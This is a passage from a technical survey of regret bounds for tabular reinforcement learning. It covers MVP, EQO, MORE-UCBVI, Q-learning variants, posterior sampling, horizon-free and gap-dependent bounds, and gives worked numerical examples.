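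Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du, who published the modified version in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2025, proved a regret bound of order min{√(H³SAK), HK} for every K ≥ 1, up to logarithms. Earlier proofs have an extra term because they replace V̂ₕ₊₁ with V^⋆ₕ₊₁ in the estimation error, and the two differ greatly early in learning.

The new proof keeps V̂ₕ₊₁ and deals with its dependence on P̂ₕ instead. The learner computes P̂ₕ from transitions at step h and V̂ₕ₊₁ from transitions at later steps. If all the visit counts were fixed in advance, the two would be independent and standard inequalities would apply. The counts are random, so the proof has to cover every possible history of counts at once. If the learner updates its estimates after each visit, the number of possible histories is exponential in K, which makes the bound useless.

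The modified MVP updates the estimate for a state-action pair only when its visit count reaches a power of two, using only the latest half of the visits. Each pair has at most about log₂K updates at each step. A profile records when these updates happen, and there are at most (4HSAK)^(HSA·log₂K + 1) profiles. The logarithm of this number is HSA times logarithmic factors. For a fixed profile, the errors over the whole run behave like a sum of independent deviations whose variances add up to about H²K, by the total-variance argument. A union bound over all profiles multiplies this variance by the logarithm of their number, so the total error is of order √(H²K · HSA) = √(H³SAK), up to logarithmic factors.

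The result also gives a policy within ε of the optimum after about H³SA/ε² episodes, for every ε up to H. Covering the profiles in the proof multiplies the quantity under the square root in the regret bound by the fifth power of a logarithm.

### Estimates that may be slightly too low

UCBVI and MVP both choose the bonus so that the estimate is almost never below the true optimum. *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025) drops this requirement. Its algorithm, EQO, uses the bonus c/N, where N is the visit count and c is the same for all state-action pairs, and does not estimate variances.

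The analysis starts from a form of Freedman's inequality, which extends Bernstein's inequality to dependent data. For any λ between 0 and 1 and up to logarithms,

|(P̂ₕ − Pₕ)Vₕ₊₁^⋆(s,a)| ≤ λ·Var/(4H) + 3H/(λN),

where Var is the variance of Vₕ₊₁^⋆ at the next state. Usually the two sources of error appear as a product, √(Var/N), and the learner needs to know the variance to cover it. Here they are separate. With c of order H/λ, the bonus covers the 1/N term and leaves the variance term uncovered, so V̂ can fall below V^⋆.

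The shortfall stays small because the variances along the optimal policy's path add up to at most H², which limits the sum of the uncovered terms to about λH/4. The backward pass averages under P̂ₕ instead of the true probabilities, and correcting for this raises the limit to 3λH/2. With high probability, V̂ is therefore at least V^⋆ − 3λH/2 in every state, a property Lee and Oh call quasi-optimism.

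The theorem covers time-homogeneous transitions. Replacing S with HS extends it to transitions that differ between steps, and the regret is then of order λHK + H²SA/λ + H³S²A. The first term comes from estimation errors, including estimates that are too low, and the second comes from the bonuses. A smaller λ means larger bonuses and more exploration. These two terms are equal at λ = √(HSA/K), where each is √(H³SAK).

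With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10 million episodes, λ is 0.01 and c is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimates may then be too low by about 0.1, compared with values of up to 10. The bonus equals the simple bonus H/√N after 10,000 visits and a tenth of it after a million.

Lee and Oh also compared EQO with five earlier algorithms, including UCBVI and MVP, on RiverSwim problems with up to 40 states. EQO had the lowest regret and took less computing time. Several algorithms with optimal rates did worse than the older UCRL2, whose rate is not optimal. RiverSwim is only one kind of problem, but the result fits the simulations of Drago and colleagues, in which unnecessarily large bonuses raised regret.

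### Removing the last logarithms

The rates above omit logarithmic factors in K. Zamir and colleagues list nine algorithms that match the lower bound up to such factors, and the leading term of each regret bound includes a factor of at least √(log K). Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, is the first whose expected regret for large K is of order √(H³SAK) with no logarithmic factors.

The usual variance-based bonus cannot achieve this rate. Its logarithm L, which contains ln K, stays the same however often the learner visits the state-action pair, so the bonuses add up to √L times √(H³SAK). Zamir and colleagues argue that the extra √L is real and not a weakness of the proof, because the bonus is larger than it needs to be. They cite a 2021 result by Kalvit and Zeevi showing that the extra factor does appear in the regret of UCB, the bandit algorithm on which UCBVI is based, whose bonus also has a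 fixed logarithm.

MORE-UCBVI borrows its solution from MOSS, a bandit algorithm that Audibert and Bubeck published in 2009. The logarithm in its bonus shrinks as the visits accumulate. In simplified form, the leading part of the bonus is

√((Var/N) · ln(B/(N·Var))), with B = HK/(SA),

where the logarithm never goes below 1. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10 million episodes, B is one million. If the variance is 1, the logarithm is 9.2 after 100 visits, 4.6 after 10,000 and 1 after about 370,000. The fixed logarithm, with δ = 1/K, would be 39 throughout.

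For one state-action pair at one step, these bonuses add up to at most 6√B + Var·N/√B over N visits. Summed over all HSA combinations, the first part becomes 6HSA√B, which is of order √(H³SAK). The variances add up to about H²K over the run, so the second part becomes H²K/√B, which is of the same order. A larger B would increase the regret from exploration, and a smaller one would increase the regret from underestimates. Without the variance inside the logarithm, the same calculation gives a bound larger by a factor of H.

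With smaller bonuses, some estimates will be too low. The usual induction then fails, because it assumes that V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least V^⋆ₕ₊₁ in every next state. Zamir and colleagues replace it with a stability lemma. If V̂ₕ₊₁ falls short in some next states, the shortfall at step h is at most (1 + 1/(16H)) times the average of those shortfalls, plus whatever the bonus at step h fails to cover. Switching from estimated to true probabilities raises the multiplier to 1 + 1/(4H), which compounds to less than 2 over H steps.

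The shortfall at the start of an episode is then at most about twice the sum of the uncovered errors along the optimal policy's path, each weighted by the probability that the optimal policy gets there. These weights depend on the true environment and not on the data, so the proof can take the expected value of each error separately and never needs all the error limits to hold at once. The optimistic bonus contains a logarithm because its error limits must all hold at once. EQO still has a logarithm for the same reason, since its limit on underestimates holds for all states together.

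The expected uncovered error at a pair is of order Var/√B, if we count variances below 1 as 1. Summing this along the optimal path gives about H²/√B per episode, or 0.1 in the example. Over K episodes, the total is again of order √(H³SAK). According to the paper's acknowledgments, language models helped to find two of these refinements, the variance inside the logarithm and the use of the stability lemma.

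The full bound is √(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)². Ignoring logarithms, the burn-in is H³S³A, as for UCBVI. MORE-UCBVI thus achieves the optimal rate without logarithmic factors for very large K, while the modified MVP achieves it up to logarithmic factors for every K. Zamir and colleagues leave reducing the burn-in and treating time-homogeneous transitions to future work.

### The rate in numbers

If we ignore constants and logarithms, average regret per episode is √(H³SA/K), which is a fraction √(HSA/K) of the horizon. This fraction falls to x after HSA/x² episodes. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, HSA is 1,000, so the bound on total regret drops below the trivial limit HK only after about 1,000 episodes. Average regret reaches 10% of H after 100,000 episodes and 1% after 10 million, which would take 116 days at one episode per second.

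Constants and logarithms make the actual guarantees much weaker. With a failure probability of 5%, the fifth power of the logarithm keeps the modified MVP's bound above HK until about 49 billion episodes, even if its unstated constant is 1. EQO has smaller logarithms but constants of 38 and 256, and with HS substituted for S, its bound falls below HK only at about 27 billion episodes. For MORE-UCBVI, the term H³S²A(log K)² alone exceeds HK until about 65 million episodes, before any constants are included. The constant in the lower bound is about 1/118. The theory therefore determines how regret grows with H, S, A and K, but leaves a very wide range for the regret itself on a problem of this size.

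The combination lock with 50 steps has two states and two actions, so √(H³SAK) is √(500,000·K). The reward is at most 1 per episode, so regret over K episodes cannot exceed K, and the bound becomes informative only after about 500,000 episodes. Random actions need far more episodes than that, but a learner that records what it has tried needs only 51. The worst-case rate also covers problems with random transitions and large rewards, which the lock does not have.

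A learner that knows the total reward is at most 1 can multiply the rewards by 50 and then run the modified MVP. This works because the algorithm's proof requires only that the total be at most H. Dividing the resulting regret bound by 50 gives √(HSAK), which is below K after 200 episodes.

### What an expected bound leaves open

A bound on expected regret still allows regret to be very large on rare runs. If expected regret is at most B, Markov's inequality shows only that regret exceeds x with probability at most B/x. In the example with 20 states, an expected regret of one million over 10 million episodes is compatible with a 1% chance that regret reaches its maximum of 100 million.

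Some bandit algorithms have this problem. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that if an algorithm achieves the lowest possible logarithmic growth of expected regret on each problem, its regret has a truncated Cauchy tail, so the probability of a regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to a cutoff. An unlucky start can make the best action look bad, and a bonus that grows with the logarithm of time takes very long to make the learner return to it. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) extends the tail analysis to broader classes of rewards, including bounded ones. These algorithms are designed for a different goal than MORE-UCBVI, so the results do not carry over directly, but a theorem about expected regret does not rule out a similar tail.

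A stronger kind of guarantee bounds regret by a function R(δ) with probability at least 1−δ, for every δ at once. *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Oh, 2026) calls this a distributional regret bound. It differs from an ordinary high-probability bound because the algorithm does not need to know δ. Expected regret is then at most the integral of R(δ) over δ from 0 to 1. If R(δ) = a + b·ln(1/δ), the integral is a + b, so the logarithmic term adds only the constant b. The usual method sets δ = 1/K, which makes that term b·ln K.

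Their algorithm EQO+ uses the smaller of c₁/N and c₂/√N as its bonus, where c₁ and c₂ can change from episode to episode. With only the c₁/N part, its regret at every failure probability δ is of order √(H³SAK) up to logarithms, after conversion to transitions that differ between steps, and grows linearly in ln(1/δ). Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from about 3 to 14. The bound on expected regret keeps a factor of about √(log K), so it is slightly weaker than that of MORE-UCBVI, but the analysis also bounds the whole tail of the regret distribution.

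The size of the bonus determines how the learner trades expected regret against rare large losses. For a bandit with A actions, K rounds and noise of unit size, Lee and Oh prove a regret bound of order K·ln(1/δ)/c₁ + c₁A, where c₁ scales the bonus. At c₁ = √(K/A), both terms are of order √(AK), apart from the factor ln(1/δ). Raising c₁ tenfold from there divides the coefficient of ln(1/δ) by ten but multiplies the expected regret by about ten. An earlier lower bound in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on bandits shows that no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff.

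Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern for a version of UCBVI with a bonus of order H√((S + K^α)/N), where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α makes very large regret less likely but raises the bound on expected regret, which is of order H³SA(S + K^α)/Δ. Here Δ is the smallest positive suboptimality gap, the value lost by taking a wrong action once. The bound grows like K^α, whereas algorithms with logarithmic bonuses can achieve logarithmic growth on the same problems.

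## Q-learning and posterior sampling

UCBVI, MVP and similar algorithms estimate every transition probability and plan in the estimated model with bonuses. Two other kinds of algorithm also have low regret. Q-learning stores only value estimates and updates them after each step. Posterior sampling keeps a model but replaces the bonus with a random draw.

### Q-learning with bonuses

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one value and one visit count for each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action. A model has a transition probability for each of these combinations and each next state, or HS²A in total. With 10,000 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, HSA is 500,000 and HS²A is 5 billion. Jin and colleagues gave the first proof that an algorithm like Q-learning can have regret of order √K without a simulator.

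All estimates start at H, and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. When it takes action a in state s at step h for the t-th time and lands in s′, it sets

Qₕ(s,a) ← (1 − αₜ)·Qₕ(s,a) + αₜ·[rₕ(s,a) + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ], with αₜ = (H+1)/(H+t).

Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the largest estimate at s′, capped at H, and the bonus bₜ is of order √(H³/t). The sum in square brackets is called the target.

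After t visits, the estimate is a weighted average of t targets. The learning rate (H+1)/(H+t) gives recent targets more weight. With H = 10 and 1,000 visits, the last 100 targets have 68% of the weight and the first 500 have 0.05%. A learning rate of 1/t would weight all targets equally, so the influence of early targets would fade slowly. Those targets contain values close to H because the learner had little data then.

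The learning rate determines how much errors can grow in the proof. An overestimate at step h+1 enters the estimate at step h on the next visit and stays in it, with decreasing weight, on all later ones. With the rate (H+1)/(H+t), these weights add up to exactly 1 + 1/H, so H steps multiply an error by at most e, as in the UCBVI proof. With the rate 1/t, the weights of the first target are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 9.8 after 10,000 visits. Ten steps could then multiply an error by about 8 billion. Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021) note in *UCB Momentum Q-learning* that nobody knows how to prove a bound for this rate that is not exponential in H.

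Forgetting old targets makes the estimate noisier because only about t/H targets count. The error is therefore of order H√(H/t) = √(H³/t), which is √H times the simple UCBVI bonus. Summed over all visits, the bonuses give regret of order √(H⁵SAK). A variance-based bonus lowers this to √(H⁴SAK), which is still a factor of √H above the optimal rate. With 10 steps, this factor means that Q-learning needs ten times as many episodes as an algorithm with the optimal rate to reach the same average regret. The variance-based version also has an extra term of order √(H⁹S³A³). With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, this term is about 32 million, and the leading term exceeds it only after a billion episodes.

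### Recovering the lost factor

UCB-Advantage, from *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020), removes the factor √H by splitting the next-step value into two parts:

Qₕ^⋆ = rₕ + PₕV^ref + Pₕ(Vₕ₊₁^⋆ − V^ref).

V^ref is a reference function, a rough estimate of Vₕ₊₁^⋆ that the algorithm eventually stops changing. Once V^ref is fixed, the algorithm can use every visit to estimate PₕV^ref. It estimates the remaining part from recent visits only, but that part is small and so has little noise. With H = 10, 10,000 visits and a reference within 1 of the optimum, the first estimate has an error of order 0.1 and the second an error of order 0.03, compared with 0.32 in plain Q-learning.

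The algorithm defines "recent" by dividing the visits to each state-action pair into stages. The first stage has H visits and each later stage is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before, so each stage covers roughly the last 1/H of the visits (*Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning using Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, 2024).

Learning the reference to accuracy β takes about SAH⁵/β² visits to each state at each step, or 10 million visits with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and β = 1. This is why the algorithm has such a long burn-in. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the burn-in by running a second Q-learning sequence that gives lower bounds on the values. The algorithm can then fix the reference early, once the upper and lower estimates are close.

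UCBMQ, the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, keeps the learning rate 1/n, where n is the number of visits, and so uses all the data. To correct the old targets it adds a momentum term,

γₙ·[Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Wₕ,ₛ,ₐ(s′)], with γₙ about H/n,

where Wₕ,ₛ,ₐ is a running average of the value functions that went into this pair's estimate. If the current value at s′ is lower than this average, the term pulls the estimate down.

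The table compares these algorithms with UCBVI, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for 10,000 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Numbers stored | Burn-in | Burn-in in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | √(H⁴SAK) | HSA | never optimal | – |
| UCB-Advantage | √(H³SAK) | HSA | H²⁷S⁶A⁴ | 6 × 10⁵³ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (Li and colleagues) | √(H³SAK) | HSA | H⁹SA | 5 × 10¹³ |
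| UCBMQ | √(H³SAK) | HS²A | H⁵SA | 5 × 10⁹ |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | √(H³SAK) | HS²A | H³S³A | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The algorithm of Li and colleagues has a shorter burn-in than UCBVI only when the number of states S exceeds H³, which is 1,000 in a ten-step problem. UCBMQ has a much shorter burn-in, but it stores a separate function W for every state-action pair and step. Zamir and colleagues say it needs less memory because it is model-free, whereas Ménard and colleagues count as many stored numbers as in a full model. The theorem of Ménard and colleagues also has a constant of 126e¹²⁷, about 10⁵⁷, which they did not try to reduce, so it establishes a rate but does not usefully bound regret in any run of realistic length.

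Ménard and colleagues also ran the algorithms on a grid with 50 states and 100 steps per episode, with the same bonus for each. UCBMQ had lower regret than the Q-learning of Jin and colleagues, but UCBVI had lower regret than both. A planner carries a new discovery back through all the steps at once, while Q-learning moves it back one step at a time, when the learner next visits the preceding state.

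### Posterior sampling

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it with data to obtain a posterior. Posterior sampling performs three steps in each episode.

1. Draw one complete model at random from the posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that model and play it for the whole episode.
3. Update the posterior with the observed transitions.

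*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) shows how posterior sampling generalises Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933 that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one.

In the machine example, suppose the learner knows everything except p, the probability that servicing a worn machine leaves it good. Servicing at step 1 is worth p + 0.4(1−p) and running is worth 0.8, so servicing is better if p exceeds 2/3. If the prior is uniform on p, a random draw exceeds 2/3 a third of the time, and the learner services the machine in about a third of its first episodes. After nine good outcomes and one bad one, the probability that a draw exceeds 2/3 is 92%. If the first service fails, that probability drops to 11%, but the learner will still try again. Because the learner explores out of uncertainty, it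 explores less as the posterior narrows.

### What the Bayesian guarantee assumes

Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved the first regret bound for this method in 2013. It concerns Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior. The proof needs no bonus. Let M be the true environment and Mₖ the model drawn in episode k. If nature really drew M from the prior, then M and Mₖ have the same distribution given the data so far, so their optimal values are equal on average. The policy πₖ is optimal in Mₖ, which gives

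E[V^⋆ in M − V^πₖ in M] = E[V^πₖ in Mₖ − V^πₖ in M].

As in the proof for UCBVI, the unknown optimal value no longer appears, and the remaining term is the error of the sampled model along the learner's own path. Bounding this error for the whole transition vector gives a sum over all visits of order H²S√(AK). The 2013 bound, for time-homogeneous transitions, is HS√(AHK).

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be low even when regret is high in some environments. Suppose the Bayesian regret is 1,000 over 10,000 episodes of ten steps. Environments with a total prior probability of 1% could then have regret of 100,000, the largest possible. A worst-case bound rules this out because it holds for every environment, so it also bounds the Bayesian regret under any prior.

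The prior must also be correct. In the machine example the true p is 0.9. If the prior allows only values of p up to 0.5, the value of servicing is at most 0.7 in every model the learner draws. The learner therefore always runs the worn machine and collects no data about servicing, so experience never corrects the prior and regret grows linearly in K.

With finitely many states, a standard prior makes the posterior easy to compute, because the learner only adds its transition counts to the prior's parameters. Guo and colleagues point out that many Bayesian methods instead rely on unrealistic modelling assumptions and approximate inference, which casts doubt on their uncertainty estimates. The proof above does not cover such methods, because it requires the model to be drawn from the exact posterior.

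### Random exploration with worst-case bounds

Making the random draws optimistic can give a regret bound that holds for every environment. OPSRL (Tiapkin et al., 2022) draws several transition vectors for each state-action pair from a widened posterior and plans with the one that gives the highest next-step value. The number of draws grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. With high probability, the chosen vector gives a value at least as high as the true one does, so the optimism proof applies and the prior need not be correct.

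SSR (single seed randomisation), which Xiong and colleagues published in the same year, adds random noise to the value estimates instead of a bonus. In each episode it draws a single random number and multiplies it by each state-action pair's uncertainty to get the noise for that pair. If the number is at least 1, which happens 16% of the time for a standard normal draw, the noise is at least as large as the uncertainty everywhere and the plan is optimistic. The proof only needs optimism in a constant fraction of episodes. With separate draws at each of H steps, positive and negative noise would partly cancel, so the noise would have to be about √H times larger.

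Zamir and colleagues list regret of order √(H³SAK) times (log K)^(3/2) for both algorithms. Jin and colleagues convert the bound for Agrawal and Jia's earlier optimistic sampling method (2017) to episodes and get at least H²S√(AK), which is larger by a factor of √(HS).

Randomness can also replace the bonus in Q-learning. RandomizedQ, from *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026), draws its learning rates at random, keeps several copies of each estimate and uses the largest. Rates that average H/t quickly erase the high starting values, which the learner needs for exploration, while rates that average 1/t give old targets too much weight. The algorithm therefore mixes two sets of estimates. It updates one set at every visit with rates near H/t, and regularly resets the other to the high starting values.

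Its regret is of order √(H⁵SAK) with high probability. This matches Q-learning with the simple bonus and is a factor of H above the lower bound. It also has a bound that is logarithmic in K if all suboptimality gaps are above some positive number. In 2023, Tiapkin and colleagues published a worst-case bound of the same order for a version that changes its policy only at the end of each stage. Wang and colleagues found that that proof needs the random weights of different targets to be independent, which is impossible because the weights add up to 1. They repaired the proof, so the bound still holds.

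On two grids and two chains of states, RandomizedQ had lower regret than the Q-learning of Jin and colleagues and both 2023 versions. Each test had only four runs, and none included a model-based algorithm. The two sets of 20 copies also require storing 40 numbers for each step, state and action, twice as many as a full model needs on the 20-state chain.

### Q-learning without optimism

Most practical Q-learning explores without bonuses or a posterior. Deep Q-Networks, which combine Q-learning with neural networks, use ε-greedy exploration. Boltzmann exploration, also common, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ) and lowers the temperature λ over time. Jin and colleagues show that ε-greedy Q-learning with zero starting values can need about A^(H/2) episodes on a version of the combination lock.

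Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning*, prove the first regret bounds for these rules without added optimism. They study the discounted setting, where the environment never resets and a reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, with γ below 1. Regret is the total loss in discounted value over N steps, scaled by 1−γ so that each step adds at most the largest reward.

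For Boltzmann exploration they set λ = 1/(b·log n) at step n, up to a constant shift in n. An action whose estimate is Δ below the best then has a relative probability of n^(−bΔ). A large b makes the learner stop exploring too early, and a small b makes it keep playing actions that are slightly worse than the best. With rewards of at most 1, the regret bound is of order

N^(1/2 + 4b/(1−γ)) + N^(1 − b·gap/2),

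where gap is the smallest positive suboptimality gap and factors that depend on γ are left out. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the best choice of b gives an exponent of 0.9994, so the bound is almost linear. Even at the largest possible gap of 10, the exponent is 0.944, and choosing the best b requires knowing the gap. These are upper bounds, and actual regret may be lower, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 2017 that Boltzmann exploration can have linear regret even in bandits.

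A smoothed form of ε-greedy does better. At step n the learner picks a random action with probability about n^(−0.1) and otherwise uses Boltzmann exploration at a temperature that falls much faster than before. The regret bound is then close to N^(9/10)/(1−γ)³, regardless of the gap. If γ = 0.9 and we ignore constants, this bound falls below the trivial limit N only after 10³⁰ steps. Singh and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning can match the N^(2/3) regret that ε-greedy achieves in bandits.

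Their result does not contradict the exponential number of attempts that the lock can require, because the analysis assumes that the learner keeps reaching every state-action pair often enough. Whatever the current estimates, the long-run frequency of the rarest pair must fall more slowly than n^(−1/6). For example, a lock might restart after each attempt and take 25 correct actions in a row. If the wrong action has the higher estimate at every step, the learner can open the lock only by making 25 random choices in a row, which has probability of order n^(−2.5).

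## Sharper bounds for long episodes, large gaps and low variance

No algorithm can beat the √(H³SAK) regret rate on every problem of a given size, but the problems that force this rate are unusually hard. Their transitions change from step to step, the gap between the best action and the others shrinks as K grows, and the learner collects either a large reward or nothing with roughly equal probability. Regret can be much lower on a problem that lacks one of these features. An algorithm can often exploit large gaps or low variance without prior knowledge that the problem has them.

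### Long episodes

Two of the three factors of H in √(H³SAK) come from the reward, which can add up to H over an episode, and the third comes from transitions that differ between steps. If the total reward is at most 1 and the transitions are time-homogeneous, the lower bound is √(SAK). Contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the learner's action has no effect on the next state, have the same lower bound. If an algorithm reaches √(SAK), planning over a million steps has no more regret than making single decisions, up to logarithmic factors.

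By 2018, several algorithms had bounds that did not grow with H after this rescaling, but their proofs assumed that the reward at each step was at most 1/H. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, suspected that such assumptions hid the difficulty of long episodes. They asked for a lower bound that grows with H when all the reward can arrive in a single step, and conjectured polynomial growth.

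The conjecture was false. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, proved a bound of order √(SAK) + S²AH² + √(S³A²H⁵) for their algorithm EULER, so H appears only in terms that do not grow with K. *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020) showed that the number of episodes needed to find a good policy grows only with the logarithm of H, although its method needs too much computation to be practical. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) gave an efficient algorithm, the original version of MVP, with regret of order √(SAK·ln H) + S²A·ln H.

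This logarithm hardly matters in practice, since ln H rises only from 2.3 to 13.8 when H goes from 10 to a million. It still leaves a theoretical gap, because with episodes of 2^K steps the bound exceeds K, the largest possible regret.

One source of the logarithm is the sum of 1/N over visits to a state-action pair, where N is the number of visits so far. With time-homogeneous transitions, the learner pools visits from all steps, so a pair can have up to HK visits and the sum can reach about ln(HK). *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) avoids this by collecting data before the main phase. If the learner starts the main phase with N₁ visits to a pair and ends with N₂, the sum over that phase is only about ln(N₂/N₁). With high probability, N₂ is at most K/δ times the largest number of visits that any policy can expect in one episode. If N₁ is a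 sizeable fraction of that number, H cancels out of the bound on N₂/N₁.

To collect these visits, the algorithm uses one policy to reach a target state and another to return to it as often as possible. Its regret is of order √(S⁹A³K), which does not depend on H. This was the first such bound for a polynomial-time algorithm, but with 20 states and 5 actions it is 800,000 times as large as √(SAK).

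### Optimal values fall as the episode runs out

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound of √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. To do this, they had to remove a second source of ln H. The transitions are the same at every step, but the optimal value function depends on how many steps remain. The estimated probabilities for one state-action pair must therefore give accurate averages for H different functions. Guaranteeing this accuracy for each of the H functions separately puts ln H in the bound, and guaranteeing it for every possible function puts S there instead.

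However, the H functions are closely related. If rewards are nonnegative and the rules are the same at every step, Vₕ^⋆(s) is at least Vₕ₊₁^⋆(s) in every state. This is because a learner with one more step can follow the best plan for the shorter time and then take an extra step, which cannot reduce its total reward. In the machine example, the value of a good machine falls from 1.7 at step 1 to 1 at step 2, and the value of a worn machine falls from 0.94 to 0.4.

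Suppose we round all values down to multiples of 1/S², which is 1/400 with 20 states. Each state's rounded value lies between 0 and 1 and can only fall as the episode proceeds, so it changes at most 400 times. The 20 values together change at most 8,000 times, so there are at most 8,001 different rounded value functions, however long the episode is. The proof needs to cover only these functions, and the logarithm of their number is about 9.

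Simple rounding can create variance where there was almost none, because two nearly equal values just above and just below a multiple of 1/400 differ by 1/400 after rounding. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values that lie far from the average next-step value and treat the rest as a separate error. This raises the number of functions to at most 12.8 million, whose logarithm is 16.4.

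The separate error needs a bound for the whole transition vector, which adds a factor of S. Zhou and colleagues use the falling values again to offset it. Under any policy, the optimal value at the next state differs from its expected value by amounts that add up to at most 2S per episode in expectation, however long the episode. The variance that remains after removing the large deviations is then at most 10/S per episode, which cancels the extra S.

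Their algorithm also avoids a long first phase of pure exploration. It plans for slightly less than the full episode and keeps the last stretch in reserve. If the learner reaches a state-action pair it has not yet learned, it drops the plan and explores for the rest of the episode. Leaving the last stretch out of the plan adds at most about √(SAK) to the total regret.

The table compares the bounds for 20 states, 5 actions and 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms. Regret cannot exceed K here because the total reward in each episode is at most 1.

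| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes until the bound is below K |
|---|---|---|
| EULER (2019) | √(SAK) + S²AH² + √(S³A²H⁵) | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| MVP, original version (2020) | √(SAK·ln H) + S²A·ln H | 17,000 |
| Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) | √(S⁹A³K) | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| Lower bound | √(SAK) | 100 |

With 20 states and 5 actions, S⁸A³ is 3.2 × 10¹², and √(SAK) exceeds it only after 10²³ episodes. Even with a million steps per episode, the bound of Zhou and colleagues is lower than MVP's only after about 10²² episodes. Their result settles how regret grows with K, S and A when K is very large, but MVP has the better guarantee for any realistic number of episodes.

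The modified MVP needs no burn-in when transitions differ between steps, but it is still unknown whether the burn-in can be removed in the time-homogeneous case. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may instead be possible to prove a lower bound of order S^(1+α)A on the extra term, for some α above 0. That would show that learning an MDP is harder than learning a contextual bandit after all. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* counts the worst-case limits as settled for several major kinds of MDP but not all. For linear MDPs, whose transitions are linear in a known feature map, *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also proves a bound without H.

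### Why both assumptions are needed

Without the limit on the total reward, regret grows by a factor of H. If the transitions can differ between steps, the lower bound rises to √(HSAK), and the argument that values fall as the episode goes on fails. For example, if a door leads to a dead end at step 1 but to a reward of 1 at step 2, the value of standing in front of it rises from 0 to 1 between those steps.

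The bound can still grow with the number of steps through S. In the combination lock, the right action depends on the position, so a time-homogeneous version needs a separate state for each position. A lock with 50 steps has 51 states, and the bound contains S = 51 where the earlier one contained H = 50. The result helps most when the episode has many more steps than there are states, for example when a learner moves around a small building for a million steps.

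### Gaps between actions

The suboptimality gap, gapₕ(s,a) = Vₕ^⋆(s) − Qₕ^⋆(s,a), is the value lost by taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. In the machine example, running a worn machine at step 1 has a gap of 0.14, and servicing a good one has a gap of 0.76. The shortfall of an episode equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions the learner takes, so regret is low if the learner seldom takes actions with positive gaps.

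UCBVI stops running the worn machine once the bonus falls below 0.14. In general, if the values at the next step are already known, dropping an action with a gap of Δ takes about H²L/Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about H²L/Δ. With δ = 1/K, the number of episodes K enters only through the logarithm L, so regret grows like ln K.

In an MDP a bad action can also look good because the learner overestimates the states that come after it. Earlier proofs of logarithmic regret dealt with this by assuming that the learner reaches every state regularly, whatever it does. Simchowitz and Jamieson needed no such assumption. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, convert their bound to transitions that differ between steps. It is of order

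ln K · [ Σ H³/gapₕ(s,a) + Z·H³/Δmin + H⁴SA·max(S,H) ].

The sum runs over all combinations of step, state and action with a positive gap. Z is the number of combinations with a gap of zero, where the action is optimal, and Δmin is the smallest positive gap. The last term hardly depends on the gaps.

### The clipping argument

The proof uses the surplus of each state-action pair, which is the amount by which Q̂ₕ(s,a) exceeds rₕ(s,a) + PₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s,a). This is the optimism that the algorithm adds at that pair alone. As in the UCBVI proof, the expected sum of the surpluses along the learner's path bounds the shortfall of an episode. Simchowitz and Jamieson prove that the shortfall is still at most 2e times this sum after we set every surplus below either gapₕ(s,a)/(4H) or Δmin/(2H) to zero.

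An optimistic learner chooses a suboptimal action only if the surplus there plus the expected overestimate at the next step is at least as large as the gap. If the surplus is less than 1/(4H) of the gap, the expected overestimate at the next step must make up almost all of the gap. The proof can then drop this surplus and compensate by increasing the later surpluses by a factor of about 1 + 1/H. Over H steps, these factors multiply to at most a constant.

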